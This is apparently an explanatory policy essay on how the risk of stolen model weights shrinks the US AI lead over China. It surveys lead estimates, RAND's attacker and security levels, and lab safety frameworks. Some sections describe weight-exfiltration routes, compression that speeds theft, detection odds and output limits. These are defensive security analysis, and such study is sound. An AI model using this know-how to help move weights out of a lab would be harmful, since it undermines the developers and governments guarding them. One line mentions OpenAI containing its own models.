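# How the risk of stolen model weights shrinks an AI lead

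## What an AI lead is and why theft could shrink it

An AI lead is how many months or years one developer or country is ahead of another in what its AI models can do. People usually measure it in months, and most of the debate is about the lead of the United States over China, the only other country with well-funded laboratories close to the frontier. An AI lead differs from a lead in shipbuilding or steel because much of it is contained in a computer file, and a rival who copies that file could close much of the gap at once.

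The file holds the model's weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. A developer trains a model by repeatedly running text and other data through it on thousands of specialised chips and adjusting the numbers to improve its outputs. Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI models, estimates that training GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, took roughly 6.6 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, though it labels the figure speculative. One chip performing a thousand trillion operations a second would need about two thousand years to do that many. The estimate leaves out what OpenAI spent on failed runs, smaller experiments and the salaries of the people who worked out what to train.

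Copying the trained weights is cheap by comparison. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* by the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026). At one byte each, they would take up 2.8 terabytes, which fits on a consumer hard drive. A copy also works as well as the original. When the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, it downloaded the weights from a public website and ran them on its own cloud servers. The copy reproduced the scores Z.ai had reported on two benchmarks, according to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026).

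Z.ai's models, including GLM-5.2, are open-weight, which means the company publishes the weights and anyone can download, run and modify them. The strongest American models are closed-weight. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) explains that the developer of a closed-weight model keeps the weights private and outsiders reach the model only through an interface the developer controls. Exfiltration is the copying of data out of its owner's systems without permission. A rival that exfiltrated a closed model's weights could then run and modify the model as freely as CAISI could with GLM-5.2.

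scaling01 distinguishes two ways to count how many months ahead an AI leader is. The backward-looking count is how long ago the leader had the capability that the rival has now, so it rests on models that already exist. The forward-looking count is how long the rival will need to reach what the leader has now, a forecast that depends on guesses about chips, talent and the pace of research. The nominal lead is the backward-looking count, with no adjustment for theft.

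The effective lead is the lead that the leader can count on after accounting for the chance and results of theft. Suppose a rival has just matched a model that a laboratory finished eight months ago, so the laboratory's nominal lead is eight months. Suppose also that the laboratory's security staff see an even chance that the rival will copy the newest model this year, and that a copy would leave the rival only two months behind. The laboratory would be unwise to schedule eight months of cautious testing, since it may well have only two. Its effective lead is shorter than eight months by an amount that depends on how likely the theft is and how much of the gap a stolen copy would close.

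### Where the claim comes from

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gave the claim its best-known form in *Situational Awareness* (2024), a series of essays on where he expected AI to go. A model is a large file on a server, he wrote, and an adversary who steals it matches the results of years of work and enormous spending. He thought stealing GPT-4, a leading model at the time, would do little for China without the methods used to build it. He worried more about the theft, a few years later, of a model able to do the work of AI researchers. Even a rival who had been far behind could then set copies of it to work on building the next model, and "any lead the US had would vanish," he wrote.

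The claim was originally conditional, about a model that did not yet exist. The condition is now closer to being met. By May 2026, Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper by the developer of the Claude models, described AI as increasingly used to help train new AI and predicted that frontier models would help build their own successors.

Aschenbrenner also considered the objection that the US would stay ahead anyway by moving faster with the same models. He thought China might well build giant computing clusters more quickly than the US, in which case equally good models could be enough for it to win. He also thought a narrow American win would still be a bad outcome, because a lead of one to two years leaves a reasonable margin for getting safety right, while a lead of one to two months leaves none. If he is right about this, theft does harm even when the thief never overtakes the leader,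 because the leader loses time it had meant to spend on caution.

In 2025, when experts put China seven to ten months behind, the argument turned to unreleased models. Christopher Covino and Oscar Delaney argued in *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, written for the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, that attention to products like ChatGPT was misplaced. They saw the real danger as the theft of internal models, which a laboratory develops, tests and uses privately before it releases them, if it ever does.

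Anthropic's 2026 releases show why that distinction matters. By scaling01's account, Anthropic's employees had access to a model named Mythos Preview from 24 February, and selected partners got it on 7 April. The public got Fable 5 in June, which scaling01 rates at almost the same level and suspects is a smaller model derived from Mythos Preview. The February version may have differed from the one Anthropic later described, so the dates are rough. Still, a thief in Anthropic's systems that winter could have had such a model about three months before anyone could buy one nearly as good. Analysts who measure a lead by release dates leave out those months, but a thief who stole the internal model would gain them along with the rest of the lead.

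In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, published by the research organisation Forethought in October, Avi Parrack (2026) calls the US lead "functionally illusory" if China or another state can acquire much or all of it overnight. The routes he has in mind are stealing weights, copying algorithmic secrets, and distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. Aschenbrenner wanted the laboratories locked down so that the US could keep its lead and have some time to spare. Parrack thinks the few months' lead in research was never the main US advantage, since the US also has about nine times China's computing power, and he concludes that the US can slow down and use the time to secure its laboratories.

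Parrack's sentence is also conditional on a theft, which may not happen. A thief can copy a file "overnight", but that doesn't mean "much or all" of the lead would go with it. One can accept everything Aschenbrenner and Parrack say about how easily files copy and still think that the effective lead is most of the nominal one.

### How large the American lead is

At the end of November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that US companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. He was explaining a delay to Anthropic's next training run, in a passage reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). "Rarely more than" makes this range a ceiling, so a gap of four months would be consistent with it. Anthropic also campaigns for tighter controls on chip exports to China, a cause that a slim lead makes more urgent.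 In June, Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* reported that David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI czar, had said the US had only a six- to nine-month lead.

Government testers' published measurements mostly fall in the same range or a little below it. In July 2026 UK AISI compared open-weight and closed-weight models on cyber tasks, such as finding and exploiting software flaws. The recent Chinese open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well as closed models released 4 to 7 months before them, down from the gap of 6 to 10 months that the institute had measured through most of 2025. In the US, CAISI found in May 2026 that DeepSeek V4 lagged the leading US models by about 8 months. In July it found that GLM-5.2, released in June, matched OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from December 2025 overall, a lag of six months. On cyber tasks alone, GLM-5.2 matched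 Anthropic's Opus 4.6 from February 2026, a lag of four months.

Epoch AI has the longest series of estimates. Its Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into a single score. On that index, Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months between 2023 and the end of 2025, with a low of four months and a high of 14. For the first five months of 2026, Epoch AI put the average lag of open-weight models behind closed ones at four months. Its newest estimate, from Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, is six to seven months, but it covers only cyber tasks. The top open model in that comparison is Z.ai's GLM-5.3. The last two estimates come from different sets of tests, so they don't show that the gap widened over the summer.

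Much of the disagreement about the size of the lead comes from the choice of tests. In July 2026, Kimi K3 beat the best American systems in a test of front-end coding (building web pages), and Axios reported the result under the headline *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). Within days, scaling01 calculated that the model was about a month and a half behind on Artificial Analysis's index and about five months behind on Epoch's. More than half of the Artificial Analysis index consists of agent tasks and short coding problems, where Chinese models do well. Epoch's index estimates the difficulty of each test and the ability of each model together, so it depends less on how much weight anyone chooses to give each test.

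Two official testers, UK AISI and CAISI, then assessed the same model's cyber skills and found them well short of the frontier (*Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). In a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the strongest US models reached step 28.5. In a separate test on 41 known flaws in a browser engine, the strongest models managed to run code of their choosing using an average of 20 of the flaws, and Kimi K3 never did.

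Some reports give the gap as a percentage, which makes it look tiny but is a poor measure of the lead in time. Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026) cited a 2.7% difference between the top US and Chinese models from Stanford University's AI Index, and the state-owned China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at around 3% in October. Scores bunch together on tests where every good model gets close to full marks. In CAISI's results, GLM-5.2 scored 98.6% on a mathematics test against 100% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, but 41.7% against 78% on a private test of rewriting programs in another language. An average that includes enough tests like the first will show near-parity even if the models differ widely on tests like the second.

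The size of a lead also depends on whether it is counted forward or backward. By scaling01's projections, Chinese laboratories would need 8.5 to 11 months from the April launch of Mythos Preview to match it. That is roughly twice the gap on the same index when counted back to the time the leader was at the rival's current level. Both numbers can be right, because the leader had just made a large jump and the backward count does not include it.

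The lead is hard to measure because laboratories on both sides may have models that nobody outside has tested. Anthropic noted in May that Chinese laboratories seemed to be moving away from open release and keeping their best models to themselves. If so, comparing open with closed models overstates the American lead. Alex Stamos, formerly Facebook's head of security, told Axios it was quite possible that Chinese developers had something very good in private. American laboratories certainly do, as Mythos Preview showed. For released models, the evidence in late 2026 suggests a nominal lead of about six months, with a plausible range of four to eight. Internal models probably lengthen the American lead, though nobody outside the laboratories can tell by how much.

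This half-year gap already reflects past leaks. *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question for pacing* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) divides Chinese capability into a homegrown part, from domestic chips, talent and data, and a part derived from the US through means such as smuggled chips, distillation and espionage. The US-derived part has already shortened the gap that Epoch AI and CAISI measure. The discount that turns a nominal lead into an effective one should therefore cover only future theft, to avoid counting past losses twice.

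### Plans that depend on a lead

The size of the lead matters most for lead-dependent plans, which work only if the leader stays ahead for some minimum time. One such plan is to act decisively first. Aschenbrenner thought that even a few months' lead in superintelligence could bring a decisive military advantage. Another, described in Anthropic's *2028*, is to use a lead of 12 to 24 months to bargain from strength, both for favourable terms with authoritarian states and in safety talks with China. A third is to use the lead to slow down so that work on preventing AI's risks can keep up, as Amodei (2026) proposed in September in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. How much time that would take is disputed. Lifland (2026) argues in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that getting the risk very low requires many years of slowdown, and that the US lead over China is far shorter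 than that.

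## How attacker capacity and lab security set the chance of theft

How far any of these plans can rely on the lead depends on how likely a theft is, which for any laboratory varies with who the attacker is and how hard they try. A security team that stops nearly every criminal gang may do little against a foreign intelligence service. That service may fail in a routine attempt but succeed if its government makes the theft a priority. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the American research organisation RAND, therefore grades attackers and defences on two matching scales. RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts, including security staff at AI companies and specialists in the US government.

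### Five grades of attacker and five levels of security

RAND grades an attack by the resources behind it, which it calls operational capacity (OC). The grade applies to each operation, so one state can run both OC4 and OC5 operations. RAND also defines five security levels (SL), each meant to stop attacks of the grade with the same number. *Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario of how AI might develop, lists the budget and time for each grade, and the team size from OC3 upward.

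| Attacker | Typical operation | Budget, time and team | Matching level | What the level adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Hobbyists and untargeted attacks | Up to $1,000; several days | SL1 | Ordinary commercial security: multifactor login, regular updates, access only for those who need it |
| OC2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts | Up to $10,000; several weeks | SL2 | Weights only on servers, physical security keys for sensitive access, outside security reviews |
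| OC3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Up to $1 million; several months; about 10 people | SL3 | Access to weights only through software that hinders copying, an insider-threat programme, two independent layers of defence |
| OC4 | Standard operations by leading intelligence agencies | Up to $10 million; about a year; about 100 people | SL4 | Limits on outgoing data built into hardware, encryption of weights even during use, four independent layers |
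| OC5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Up to $1 billion; several years; about 1,000 people | SL5 | A completely isolated network, supervision of everyone with access, exceptionally trusted suppliers, eight independent layers |

OC4 operations are more routine than their budget suggests. RAND says the leading cyber powers can carry out more than 100 of them a year. OC5 operations are rare even for these states, probably because few targets are given such high priority, more than because of a shortage of staff. RAND cites a 2023 statement in which the FBI director implied that China had more than 175,000 hackers, and an OC5 team would need less than 1% of them. The budgets also overstate what one more attack costs a state, because it has already paid for many of its tools and can reuse them.

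SL1 and SL2 consist mostly of good commercial practice, applied thoroughly. RAND doesn't expect SL2 to stop insiders, though it warns that they are one of the biggest risks to a system at that level. SL3 does address insiders, by reducing the number of people who can reach the weights and making the rest work through software that prevents them from copying the whole file. At SL4, RAND no longer trusts software at the most critical points and wants the limits built into hardware. It expects this step to reduce a laboratory's productivity and convenience more than any earlier one. SL5 disconnects the weights from every outside network, except where customers are using the model, and puts security ahead of keeping the service running.

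The levels need to cover so much because a thief could get closer to the weights in many ways. RAND lists 38 such methods, or attack vectors, in nine categories.

| Category | Vectors | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 4 | Using a software flaw that the maker does not yet know about |
| Compromising existing credentials | 4 | Tricking an employee into giving up a password |
| Undermining the access control system | 4 | Exploiting a weakness that someone planted in a login product |
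| Bypassing the main security system | 3 | Finding a second, less protected copy of the weights |
| AI-specific attacks | 5 | Exploiting flaws in machine-learning software |
| Nontrivial access to data or networks | 3 | Picking up stray electronic signals from equipment |
| Unauthorised physical access | 7 | Planting a device, or an armed break-in |
| Supply chain attacks | 3 | Tampering with equipment the laboratory buys |
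| Human intelligence | 5 | Bribery, extortion, or getting a spy hired |

RAND found evidence that attackers had already used the vast majority of the 38 attack vectors in the real world. Some are cheap, such as a $180 USB cable that gives an attacker full remote control of a device. Others are available only to states. RAND and its experts scored how likely a single operation at each grade, from OC1 to OC5, would be to carry out each attack against an average technology company. They judged eight of the vectors infeasible for OC1 to OC3 but feasible for OC4 or OC5. A company that has prepared only for criminals may have no defence against those eight.

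### A security level as a match between two sides

A security level rates a laboratory's defenses against a matching class of attacker. A laboratory at SL3 can probably stop an OC3 attack, but its rating offers no assurance against OC4 or OC5. RAND's wording is weaker for the top level. Systems at SL1 to SL4 "can likely thwart" their matching attackers, whereas an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed to thwart most" OC5 operations. Because the level is relative to attackers, it can drop when they improve, even if nothing changes at the laboratory.

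A laboratory can't reach a security level just by working through a checklist. RAND gives a benchmark set of measures for each level but warns that these are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime. Strong encryption on the main servers doesn't protect the weights if a researcher has left a copy on a less secure one. Adding independent layers of security calls for the same caution. If each layer had a one in three chance of failing, independently of the others, two layers would let through one attack in nine and eight layers about one in 6,600. In practice, a trusted employee who becomes a spy could get past several layers at once.

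RAND put no number on "likely", but Dean does, so forecasters can use his version of the levels. In it, a laboratory has reached a given level if it has a 95% chance of defending its weights against the matching attacker trying to steal them in under two months.

If each attempt at theft has a 5% chance of success, ten independent attempts give a thief a 40% chance of succeeding at least once, and fourteen make success slightly more likely than not. Real attempts are not independent. A defence that has stopped a method once will probably stop it again, though attackers also learn from failure. Still, a high security level does not make theft unlikely if rivals keep trying.

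Dean's test has a two-month limit, but OC4 operations last about a year and OC5 operations several years, so a laboratory could pass the test and lose the file in the fifth month. Slowing a thief down still protects part of the lead, even when it does not prevent the theft. A thief who needs five months to get the file out ends up with a model that is at least five months old, and the leader may have built a better one by then.

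The numbers are least reliable for the attackers who matter most to the US lead over China. RAND's experts largely agreed on what amateurs and criminals can do and on what SL1 and SL2 require, but they disagreed widely about the top two levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could ever seriously hinder an OC5 operation. One reason to lean towards the pessimists is that many of the national security experts RAND spoke to said the vast majority of highly resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public, so counting only public cases underestimates the threat. Dean also reports that an anonymous poll at AI security workshops found a strong consensus that a state would steal a frontier American model before 2030. Attendees probably worry about theft more than most people, but they also know the defences better.

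### Why the size of the file helps the defender

Model weights are awkward to steal because the file is so large. A thief has to move terabytes of data, either on a physical device or through a network connection that the laboratory controls. RAND points out that most people who use a model need only its outputs, which are tiny by comparison, so a laboratory can keep the weights behind a low-bandwidth connection and still let people work. An engineer can carry a password or an idea out in their head. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) apply RAND's grades to such ideas and find them far harder to contain than weights.

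How long a theft over the network takes is a matter of division:

transfer time = size of the file ÷ outgoing bandwidth available to the thief

A 10-terabyte model contains 80 trillion bits. A thief could copy all of it in 22 hours over a connection of one gigabit per second, which is common in offices and many homes. If the laboratory limited outgoing traffic to 10 megabits per second, the copying would take 93 days. To make the theft take the two months in Dean's definition, the laboratory would have to keep the thief below about 15 megabits per second.

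These times assume the thief sends the file at full size. Brown, Rivera and colleagues found in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) that a thief could shrink the weights by a factor of 16 to 100 and later restore a working model, which could cut the time from months to days. The effect on the 10-terabyte example would be as follows.

| Outgoing bandwidth | Full size | Shrunk 16 times | Shrunk 100 times |
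|---|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 22 hours | 83 minutes | 13 minutes |
| 100 megabits per second | 9 days | 14 hours | 2 hours |
| 10 megabits per second | 93 days | 6 days | 22 hours |
| 1 megabit per second | 2.5 years | 58 days | 9 days |

The evidence is much better for the lower end of that range than for the upper end, and all of it comes from models far smaller than frontier models. A model with 1.5 billion weights, shrunk about 16 times and then restored, scored 54.9% on a test of general knowledge, compared with 56.5% for the original. A model with 7 billion weights did worse, falling from 70.5% to 48.5% after being shrunk about 11 times, though Brown and colleagues put much less work into restoring it. Their evidence for shrinking by more than 100 times comes from a model with 70 billion weights, but they measured only how closely the shrunken weights matched the originals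 and did not test the restored model.

They also found signs that larger models are easier to compress. If so, the danger grows with model size. But their compression factors are measured from two bytes per weight, and many developers already store the models they serve at one byte per weight or less. A thief would gain less from compressing those models further.

A long transfer protects the weights only if defenders are monitoring for theft. Brown and colleagues calculate the thief's chance of success from a fixed daily chance of detection. If that chance is 1%, a 93-day transfer succeeds 39% of the time and a six-day transfer 94% of the time. At the 0.1% they assume, even the 93-day transfer succeeds 91% of the time. Their model assumes the thief has already broken in and can read the unencrypted weights, so these odds cover only the last step of a theft.

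A strict limit on outgoing data is the simplest of the defences they studied, and they call it one of the most effective. How low a laboratory can set the limit depends on what the model is for. They estimate that a typical user of a text service receives about ten pages a day, or 30 kilobytes. For 100 million users, that is 3 terabytes a day, or about 280 megabits per second, many times more than the limit of 15 megabits per second that would hold a thief off for two months. Services that also send images, voice and video need far more. A model used only inside the laboratory needs much less. If 2,000 employees each received a hundred times as much text as that typical user, the total would average less than one megabit per second.

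This probably explains part of a dispute among RAND's experts. Some called output limits incredibly useful and said they hardly affect legitimate work, while others called them ineffective and very harmful to that work. The first group has the better case when only the laboratory's own staff use the model. A model that serves the public has to send out so much data that a limit on the total gives little protection.

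Other defences change the weights themselves. Training a model so that its weights are harder to compress gave a gain of only 3% to 10%. A lab could also keep rearranging the weights, without changing what the model does, so that pieces stolen on different days do not fit together. Brown and colleagues showed that a thief could easily undo this for a single layer, but that rebuilding a whole model was much harder.

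They prefer forensic watermarks, hidden marks in the weights that record where a copy was and when. Marking one layer takes about a tenth of a second on a single chip. The mark survived further training, but they did not test it against a thief trying to remove it. A watermark doesn't prevent theft, but the leader could use it to learn that its lead has shrunk. That would require examining the rival's copy, which a government running stolen weights in secret is unlikely to allow.

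### What Security Level 5 asks for

In a 2024 report, RAND concluded that SL5 was "currently not possible". A year later, the report's lead author, Nevo, wrote in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that if US national security depended on protecting AI from hostile states tomorrow, the country would still be years away from being able to protect it.

The most detailed plan so far comes from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that works with security engineers from the frontier laboratories. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is the first draft of its standard, published in March. It is written for a laboratory that is close to fully automating AI research and faces an attacker with 1,000 experts, years to work and up to $1 billion.

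All work on the most sensitive models would take place on a network with no outside connections. This network would contain "weight enclaves", the only places where machines can access the weights. Nobody may write code interactively in an enclave, and a program can run there only after it has passed testing and been cryptographically signed. Researchers would do their everyday work elsewhere on the isolated network and send requests to the enclaves.

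A physical device then limits how much data can leave each enclave. The laboratory sets the limit according to the model's size, so that removing the weights would take unacceptably long. Thiergart and colleagues intend this limit to hold even if every other defence has failed unnoticed. They acknowledge that it works only while the weights are much larger than the outputs people need, and Brown and colleagues' results narrow that margin. They suggest ways to recover some of it, such as removing the model's intermediate reasoning from its answers before they leave the enclave.

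The limit also makes legitimate work harder. Each enclave has to fit in a single facility, and anything too large for the connection has to travel on encrypted disks. Companies that now train one model across several sites might have to stop. Thiergart and colleagues list this among their open questions and ask for ideas.

Laboratories have to start much of the remaining work years before they need it. The buildings follow the US government's rules for rooms that hold classified intelligence, with continuous walls, no windows unless safety codes require them, guarded double doors and shielding against stray radio signals. Shielding is hard to add later. Commercial builders also have little guidance on it, because current standards rarely require enough shielding outside classified sites, according to FAI's *Data Center Security Standards for AI*.

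More secure chips take just as long. Thiergart and colleagues want AI chips that decrypt the weights only inside the chip itself, so that a thief who controls the rest of the computer cannot read them. Nvidia's Blackwell chips offer some of this protection, but they rely on the computer's main processor for part of it, and commercial products generally do not claim to withstand an attacker with physical access to the hardware. Manufacturers have to build in stronger protection before they finalise a chip's design, so a laboratory that wants better chips in 2029 has to be talking to them now.

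Staff vetting is slow for a different reason. The standard has five grades of trust for employees. Those in the top grade look after the weights, and they go through in-depth interviews and a new check every 13 months. Only they may enter the secure areas without an escort, and even they may not enter alone. A private company can read only the records the law allows, so Thiergart and colleagues doubt that its checks would expose an agent sent by a capable state. The government could do better, but its usual process does not suit the industry. In *Security*, a talk given while the task force was preparing its work, Thiergart (2025) said that US clearances are too slow for AI companies, which also employ many foreign researchers they cannot replace.

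The task force aims to give laboratories the option of SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to let them implement it within six months of deciding to. That timeline assumes they have already spent years preparing buildings, chips and people. Dean estimates that getting from SL3 to SL5 would take about 12 months, in a scenario where the government makes security a top priority and AI with superhuman hacking skill is available by then. A laboratory that waits until it discovers that its model is worth stealing would probably take longer than either estimate.

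People who work on SL5 expect to need the government for more than vetting. Only the government and its contractors can get some of the best equipment, such as the strongest class of network encryption device. Nevo adds that agencies have been reluctant to share some of their methods for making hardware tamper-resistant. He also wants intelligence agencies to test the laboratories' systems by attacking them every quarter, because commercial testers cannot replicate a state's attacks.

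Nevo's other reason is that a company suffers only part of the harm when someone steals its model, and falls behind its competitors if it alone pays for heavy security. He therefore proposes a government-led programme covering software, hardware, personnel, facilities and support services such as counterintelligence. It would start with small pilot sites that run models but don't train them, then expand to full-scale, government-owned data centres costing tens of billions of dollars. Most of the security professionals Dean polled also thought SL5 would need government help.

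Progress since then has been partial. In August, RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) described an SL5 facility for running finished models that a builder could start on now with proven technology, a large change from "not possible" two years earlier. The design has fixed software, very limited connections and tightly controlled entry, and RAND recommends it for national security work, emergency response and pilot projects. It protects only trained models. A laboratory that trained a model at SL3 and then moved it there would have left the weights exposed throughout training, and a thief needs only one copy. Official standards are also being developed. The agenda that NIST (2026), the US standards agency, published for a July workshop included the task force's SL5 work, a RAND standard for SL3 and a framework from CAISI for securing AI data centres.

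### How AI strengthens both attack and defence

AI is already changing what attackers can do, while the builders of SL5 are planning for 2028. Anthropic's Mythos Preview can read a program, find where it might fail and write a working attack with little human help. In UK AISI's tests, it was the first model to complete a simulated attack on a company network, succeeding in three of ten attempts, although nobody was defending the network. RAND grades attackers on the assumption that their skill comes from people. But a team of ten with a model like this may be able to do some of what used to take a hundred, so a laboratory that was safe from OC3 attackers in 2024 may not be safe from them now.

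Defenders can use the same model to find the flaws first. In *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, Mosk (2026) studied what happened when they got a head start. Through Project Glasswing, launched in April 2026, Anthropic gave a group of large American organisations, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and Amazon's cloud business, early access to Mythos Preview so that they could search their own and open-source software for flaws. Mosk compared them mainly with Chinese firms, which could not join because Anthropic bars them from all its models.

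Relative to the Chinese firms, the firms with access more than doubled their disclosures of flaws, adding about 36 per firm per month. Disclosures of high-impact flaws rose by about 150%. The firms took no longer than before to fix flaws people reported to them, so the extra discoveries did not overwhelm their engineers. The share of flaws that attackers exploited within a month of disclosure fell by about two thirds from 1.4%.

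The share of disclosed flaws that attackers exploited fell, but the number they exploited did not change. If a firm discloses twice as many flaws and attackers exploit the same number as before, the share halves. Mosk's data are good evidence that the extra disclosures did not help attackers exploit more flaws, which was a serious worry, but much weaker evidence that attackers got into fewer systems. Mosk also counts flaws that firms disclosed and fixed, and the data don't show whether users installed the fixes.

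Installing fixes is often the slow part. RAND describes how the theft of data from the password manager LastPass began with a flaw in a media program on an employee's home computer, more than two years after a fix had come out. Nevo fears that such delays will favour attackers, who can use a new AI tool on the day they get it, while defenders have to evaluate it, get approval and roll it out across critical systems. Glasswing shows that some very large firms can avoid the delay if they get the tool early, but this does less to protect those who rely on their software and update it late.

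The net effect in 2026 is probably positive for a laboratory guarding its weights. AI companies depend on operating systems, cloud services, chips and network equipment from several of the Glasswing firms, and those firms have now fixed many flaws that a thief might have used. The Chinese models available during most of the study were much weaker than Mythos Preview at writing attacks. On one test of this skill, GLM-5.2 scored 21.4 and Mythos Preview scored 57.2. But the best Chinese open-weight models are only months behind on cyber tasks, so the head start is temporary. An attacker with a comparable model will find whatever flaws are left, and the fixes will not protect a laboratory that has not installed them by then.

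Even a fast response may come too late to protect weights on an open connection. Mosk cites research showing that a previously unknown flaw stays unpatched for a median of nine days after someone detects an attack on it. A gigabit connection can transfer a 10-terabyte file in one day. More and better AI for finding flaws therefore strengthens the case for defences that do not depend on flawless software. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, calls for hardware-enforced protection of weights. The physical limit on outgoing data in the SL5 draft also avoids relying on flawless software, since it slows thieves down however many flaws they know about. Hardware and buildings take longer to prepare than any other part of SL5, and AI that finds software flaws does little to speed them up.

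## How well the leading labs protect their weights today

No leading AI company publicly promises to keep its weights from a state that has made stealing them a top priority. Most aim to stop weaker attackers, and some don't name an attacker. The companies make these promises in their safety frameworks, which set out what each will do as its models become more dangerous.

### What the companies promise

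Anthropic has published the most specific list of the attackers its security is meant to stop. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) defines a security standard called ASL-3, which the company has applied to its strongest models since May 2025. The standard is meant to protect against criminal groups, corporate spies, most employees, and state programmes that use broad, untargeted methods. It excludes state programmes that target Anthropic specifically and a handful of non-state groups with similar resources. In RAND's terms, the standard covers most OC3 attackers but not OC4 or OC5 attackers.

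The ASL-3 standard also doesn't cover theft by some of Anthropic's own staff. Earlier versions excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. In May 2025 the company widened the exclusion to all sophisticated insiders and to anyone a state has compromised. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) explains the change by saying that ASL-3 is mainly meant to stop people using a model to make chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic thinks that danger comes from large numbers of users getting round a model's safeguards, so the few employees able to steal the weights add little to it. This may well be right about weapons, but it doesn't apply to an AI lead, because a rival state needs only one copy and can get it by recruiting one employee.

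Version 3.4 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect in July 2026, separates what Anthropic plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For models that could replace scarce weapons experts, or that could automate or dramatically speed up AI research, Anthropic recommends that the industry have security roughly at SL4, but does not commit to that level itself. It argues that if one developer stopped to build better protections while the others carried on, the least careful developers would set the pace. The first version of the policy was stricter, committing Anthropic to pause if it could not put the required protections in place in time, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts.

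The gap between the two columns matters now because Anthropic announced in a November 2026 securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated research, based on the progress it expected. By its own recommendation, frontier developers should therefore have something like SL4 today. Anthropic's plan for this stage includes research projects on extreme security and much closer monitoring of its internal work, but it sets no security level. It does promise to delay in two cases. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon build a comparable model, it will delay until it can argue strongly that the risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model, or is about to, can already make that argument, it will delay until its own protections reduce risk at least as well as theirs. Neither promise is likely to take effect soon, because other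 companies are close behind and their protections are hard to judge from outside.

Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap (2026), last updated in October, gives a better idea of where the work stands. In May the company doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years. By October it had built a prototype of its main research work on an isolated network, mostly to measure how much productivity it would lose, but had put less effort into the physical security to go with it. It planned to start running some models in isolated environments soon. It aims to harden its internal systems broadly by July 2027, although it thinks its models could automate the work of top research teams as soon as early 2027. It regards its weights as highly protected against most attackers, but says it "cannot assure a specific level of effectiveness against future attackers".

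OpenAI describes its protections but doesn't say which attackers they should stop. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet Californian and European rules, lists encryption of weights in storage and in transit, multi-person approval for access, staff screening, and blocking running models' outgoing connections unless someone allows them. These measures are sensible, and some appear at RAND's higher levels. But the encryption leaves weights readable while a model is running, which is the gap RAND wants closed at SL4. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* had already criticised OpenAI in 2025 for not saying which attackers it planned to withstand.

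OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards during development for any model that reaches the "Critical" level of a dangerous capability, whether or not the company plans to release it. In August 2026, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out this level for Astra, a model it had not yet released. According to its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company then introduced stronger encryption and other protections for the weights, and paused any internal work on Astra that did not meet the new requirements.

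Eleven days later, a significant number of those workloads were still on hold, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). OpenAI was also rebuilding its research systems so that a break-in at one point would not by itself open a route to the internet. It did this mainly to contain its own models, after an incident involving the AI platform Hugging Face, but the same barriers also hinder human thieves. The amount of work that had to stop suggests that, before August, OpenAI's research environment was much more open than it should have been for its newest models.

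Google DeepMind ties its targets to RAND's levels. In the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, it recommended SL2 for models that could give serious help with weapons or cyberattacks, SL3 for models that substantially accelerate AI research, and SL4 for models that could fully automate it. Like Anthropic, it presented the higher targets as recommendations for the field and said its own adoption might depend on what others did. In its August 2025 framework, xAI promised security sufficient against a "motivated non-state actor", which excludes states. Meta named no attacker in its February 2025 framework. For its most dangerous models, it promised to limit access to a small number of experts and to prevent exfiltration as far as was technically feasible and "commercially practicable", a condition that would make the promise hard to break.

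### How secure they probably are

A framework states what a laboratory intends, and its actual security level could be higher or lower. The best-known outside estimate is Thiergart's, from May 2025. She thought most frontier laboratories were just finishing SL2 and getting solidly to SL3, that the most advanced might be starting on parts of SL4, and that some were much further behind. She knows the companies through the SL5 Task Force, but stressed that none of this was public. She also said that researchers sometimes still kept weights on their own hardware and laptops. RAND's SL2 calls for storing weights only on servers, so any laboratory where this was common had not finished SL2.

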